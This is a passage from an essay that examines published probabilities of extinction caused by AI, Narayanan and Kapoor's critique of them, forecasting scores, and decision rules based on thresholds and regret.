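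Hubinger's post doesn't show how the figure was derived. Its one stated reason, the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, bears on whether such a system would be safe but not on whether anyone will build one by 2036. Two of Carlsmith's reviewers arrived at 2%, one doubting that anyone would build the technology in time and the other that it would do great damage. Readers of Hubinger's post can't tell which kind of doubt keeps the figure from being higher, or how much it should rise if superintelligence seemed certain to arrive by 2036. In an earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", so the estimate must rest mainly on beliefs about systems that don't exist yet. "More than 10%" also gives only a lower limit and would fit a belief of 11% or 60%.

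### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest argument against using such numbers two years before Hubinger's post. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a person who gives odds on a horse race needn't explain them, because others can decline the bet, but a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify itself. In a liberal democracy, it shouldn't do so on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden some people and companies heavily and others not at all. A forecaster whose number is used to justify such a policy must therefore be able to persuade a sceptic. They see three ways to do that, and argue that all three fail for extinction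 caused by AI.

Risk estimates are usually based on past frequencies, which work well when the new case resembles the old ones. In car insurance, for example, the choice of comparison group might change an estimate by only 20%. Choosing a comparison group is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

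A reliable model can replace past cases. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but they can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical process. The course of AI depends on inventions and governments, which nobody knows how to model in this way. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain's, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than the asteroid calculation, and such estimates don't address loss of control.

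That leaves judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, even though the participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI system might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

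The division into three routes is too neat. The 1975 reactor study combined failure records, a model and judgement to estimate the chance of a core melt, which was then unprecedented in such reactors. Its estimate was probably within a factor of ten of the truth. So an estimate for an unprecedented event can be useful if most of the steps leading to it have precedents. But the last steps towards extinction by AI have none, and forecasters disagree most about those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers for them are based on little except judgement.

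### Whether a track record could help

A forecaster who gives no explanation for a probability might still ask to be trusted because of past accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill at forecasting elections doesn't necessarily carry over to AI, and that scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event. One always states it, while the other says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score, which is based on the log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating tiny risks can't be detected in practice.

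Those totals are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough with either score. Only one in a hundred of these concerns an event rarer than 1%, so about 1,000 questions on rare events alone would be enough. Detecting gross exaggeration would take even fewer. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. If the 1% estimates were right, about three of the events would happen, and there would be only a 5% chance that none did. Researchers can therefore detect inflated estimates of small risks in general. They can't tell whether someone who exaggerates the danger of lightning or asteroids also exaggerates the danger of AI, so the objection about comparable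 cases is the stronger one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high answers. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. They argue that a forecaster with a wide range in mind should therefore report its higher end. A note in their piece is more exact: such a forecaster does best by reporting the mean. If a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, the mean is about 5%. That is also the right probability for a bet, as the argument over Bates's simulation showed, even though it looks exaggerated next to a possibility 500 times lower.

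Narayanan and Kapoor also expected exaggeration because of who makes the forecasts. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In groups devoted to AI safety, a high p(doom) can also signal commitment. These biases are plausible, but nobody has measured their size. Narayanan and Kapoor added that if any estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because earlier research had found superforecasters more accurate than subject experts. Later evidence has weakened this claim. The two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's first 38 questions, and the experts did better on those about AI.

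Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to all forecasts about AI. Milestones such as test scores and economic effects come often enough that we can tell who is good at predicting them, provided that the event is clearly defined. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

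### Numbers hidden in words

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number still make probability judgements. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and Lambert calls the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology with a p(doom) of 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies that an optimist's number is around 0.015%. "Negligible" could mean that or one in a billion, and readers tend to guess wrongly what probability a writer means by such words.

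Stating numbers also lets other people find contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, but also gives a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will black out a country and says that such an attack would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. The risk must then be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated figure. Nobody could have caught this contradiction if the sceptic had said only that extinction was very unlikely and that a blackout would be worrying.

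A series of numbers can also show when opinion is changing. On Metaculus, the combined probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Meanwhile, politicians and newspapers described an invasion as anything from a "distinct possibility" to something that would not happen.

Accountability works less well for forecasts of extinction. Humanity's survival until 2036 wouldn't refute Hubinger, because a 10% risk of extinction still makes survival 90% likely. A 0.1% risk would make it 99.9% likely, so survival would shift the odds between those two estimates by only about a tenth. Hubinger's answers to questions about the next year or two of AI progress would be more revealing, but mainly about the early steps. Lambert similarly argues that researchers at the leading companies have repeatedly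 been right about AI's capabilities, but that this doesn't mean their forecasts of what comes next are right.

Another objection, from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that it is low or that limits on AI development are unnecessary. The reader accepted the essay's advice to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also do some good if it is high.

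Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this. In a note, they argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom, so overestimates deserve more scrutiny than underestimates. A person can accept this principle and still believe that the risk is 10%. The principle also doesn't support their further claim that limits on AI development would probably increase the risk. That claim is also a forecast about something unprecedented, so it needs the same kind of justification as Hubinger's.

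*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops this position into a policy of resilience, in which society prepares to limit and absorb the damage from AI whatever form it takes. It also makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

### Borrowed authority

After Hubinger's post, other critics objected to how a bare percentage affects its audience. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that when the public hears "10%" from the head of alignment science, people assume it is an expert estimate backed by evidence. Epidemiologists could study infected populations and earlier outbreaks during the Covid pandemic, but nobody has such data on extinction by AI. Gold thinks researchers should explain how things could go wrong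 without making up a number.

Gold also complains that Hubinger and Coxon have each worked for less than a decade. This point is weaker, because another 20 years of experience would not have given them any feedback on extinction forecasts either. And when a warning has no number, readers have to supply their own, which they may do badly. But Gold's main criticism is sound. Careful readers could tell from "I personally think" that the figure was an opinion, but some of the coverage dropped that qualification.

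Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford reports. According to Scribner, he said on CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Quoting his 10–20% without these remarks misrepresents him. The remarks don't contradict his estimate, because a person can have a degree of belief and also think it poorly supported.

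Harford doubts that exchanging P(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a conversation about AI, partly because people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. Even an accurate estimate can leave out the details needed to act on it. A maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power without seriously considering what form the computers would take. The company could have forecast demand perfectly and still not have foreseen laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk of extinction was exactly 10% would not know whether to guard laboratories, computer networks or power stations.

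According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety say that the next generation of planes has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison helps to explain the alarm, but a passenger would also refuse to board at 1% or 0.1%, so the decision not to board doesn't depend on whether 10% is right.

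### Rounding and false precision

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. If the extra precision carried no information, rounding the numbers would do no harm. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. They rounded the forecasts to a few values, matching the verbal categories that intelligence analysts use, and scored them again. Rounding consistently reduced accuracy, and the best forecasters lost the most.

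The arithmetic of the Brier score explains why. If an event's true probability is p and someone states q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is unavoidable and the second is the penalty for being wrong. With seven equal bands, forecasts of 1% and 13% both become about 7%. If a forecaster was right to say 1%, this adds (0.07 − 0.01)², or 0.0036, to the expected score. If the choice between 1% and 13% was mostly noise, rounding removes some of the noise along with the detail, so it does little harm to the score and may even improve it. The study is therefore good evidence that skilled forecasters' exact percentages contain information about world politics.

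This may not carry over to extinction by AI. The tournament's questions resolved soon, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes, and the researchers could check whose extra digits made their forecasts more accurate. Nobody has such feedback on events that are unique and decades away. The score is also insensitive to errors in very small probabilities. Rounding a correct forecast of one in a million up to 7% adds 0.0049 to the score, hardly more than rounding 1% up to 7% does, although the first forecast becomes too high by a factor of 70,000 and the second by a factor of seven. People who disagree about extinction risk often differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

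The main problem with "more than 10%" is validity, since nobody can show that the estimate tracks the risk. False precision is a lesser concern because the figure is already very imprecise. Neither rounding the number nor replacing it with "fairly likely" can make the estimate valid.

### Finding the threshold

A policymaker doesn't always need to know the probability of a catastrophe. For a given precaution, it may be enough to know whether the probability is above the level at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the risk that the precaution removes and C the precaution's cost. The expected saving is p × r × L, so the precaution is worth taking if

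p > C / (r × L).

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, and that three possible precautions would each remove a fifth of the risk. For the range of plausible probabilities, take the final medians of the two groups that debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023, which were 0.12% and 20% by 2100. The costs and the loss are invented:

| Cost | Threshold | Where the range of 0.12–20% lies | Decision |
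|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% | Entirely above | Take the precaution |
| $1.5 trillion | 7.5% | On both sides | Depends on the probability |
| $6 trillion | 30% | Entirely below | Decline |

The sceptics' and the concerned group's risk estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, yet with these values both groups should accept the cheapest precaution and reject the most expensive one. Their disagreement affects only whether they should accept the precaution in between.

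The result depends on the value given to the loss. If the loss is ten times larger, every threshold is ten times lower. The threshold for the $6 trillion precaution falls to 3%, and it becomes one of the disputed ones. Some people consider extinction infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. The threshold is then zero, and any precaution with any chance of helping is worth any finite cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. With an infinite loss, forecasts don't affect the decision, because a probability of one in a billion justifies the same precautions as 10%.

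A calculation that seems to avoid the need for p can still depend on an estimate that is at least as hard to make, such as how much a piece of research would reduce the risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety while unsure how worried to be about extinction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he argues that if mathematicians can reduce the probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is 0.001 times the world's population, so it assumes a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If the work instead removes 0.1% of a 10% risk, the expected saving is about 800,000 lives.

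### Choosing when the range crosses the threshold

The $1.5 trillion precaution is worth taking if the probability is 20% but not if it is 0.12%. Someone willing to settle on a single probability can compare it with the 7.5% threshold, while someone who considers every such number arbitrary can look for a robust option, one that does reasonably well across the whole range even if it is never the best.

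A common way to find one is to minimise the maximum regret. Regret is the difference between an option's expected result and the result of the best option at the same probability. Add a smaller precaution that costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk. The table gives expected net benefits compared with doing nothing, in billions of dollars:

| | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 20% | Largest regret |
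|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Small precaution | −88 | 1,900 | 600 |
| Large precaution | −1,476 | 2,500 | 1,476 |

The small precaution has the smallest maximum regret because it is never far from the best choice, though it isn't the best at either end of the range. It is better than doing nothing if the risk is above 1%, and the large precaution is better still only if the risk is above 14%. A government could take the small precaution now and move to the large one if new evidence raised the estimate above 14%.

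Other rules give different answers. One is to pick the option with the best worst-case result. Every option does worst when the risk is 20%, so only that figure matters under this rule, and it leads to the large precaution. Minimising regret also includes the harm from a false alarm, so it better suits people who fear overreaction as well as catastrophe.

Both rules still require judgement, because somebody has to decide which estimates belong in the range. Scribner reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the risk at 99.99%. If the range extends that far, the large precaution has the smallest maximum regret, since choosing the small one could forgo $8.6 trillion. One very high estimate can therefore decide the policy, however many people disagree with it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publicly and clearly explain the process and evidence behind each forecast.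 This would be a sensible condition for letting an estimate set either end of the range. Hubinger's sentence would not meet it without a derivation, nor would an unexplained estimate of "negligible".

The share of the risk that a precaution removes, r, is also a guess, and it may be negative. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the AI companies as trapped because each believes that stopping alone would hand the lead to whoever worries least. If that is right, a pause by one careful company might remove none of the risk or add to it, in which case no value of p would justify the pause. Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal them, and the companies could then not slow down even if they saw their own systems going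 wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limits on AI development would backfire.

Another reader of their essay noticed that p(doom) leaves this effect out. For an asteroid, analysts can calculate the risk if nobody acts and then the benefit of deflecting it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them, and it is unclear how much of that work forecasters assume in their estimates. Forecasters who want to inform a decision would do better to give the risk both with and without a particular policy. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and thinks a treaty would halve it has more reason to support the treaty than someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks the treaty would remove only a fiftieth of it, because the first person expects a reduction of 1 percentage point and the second expects 0.4.
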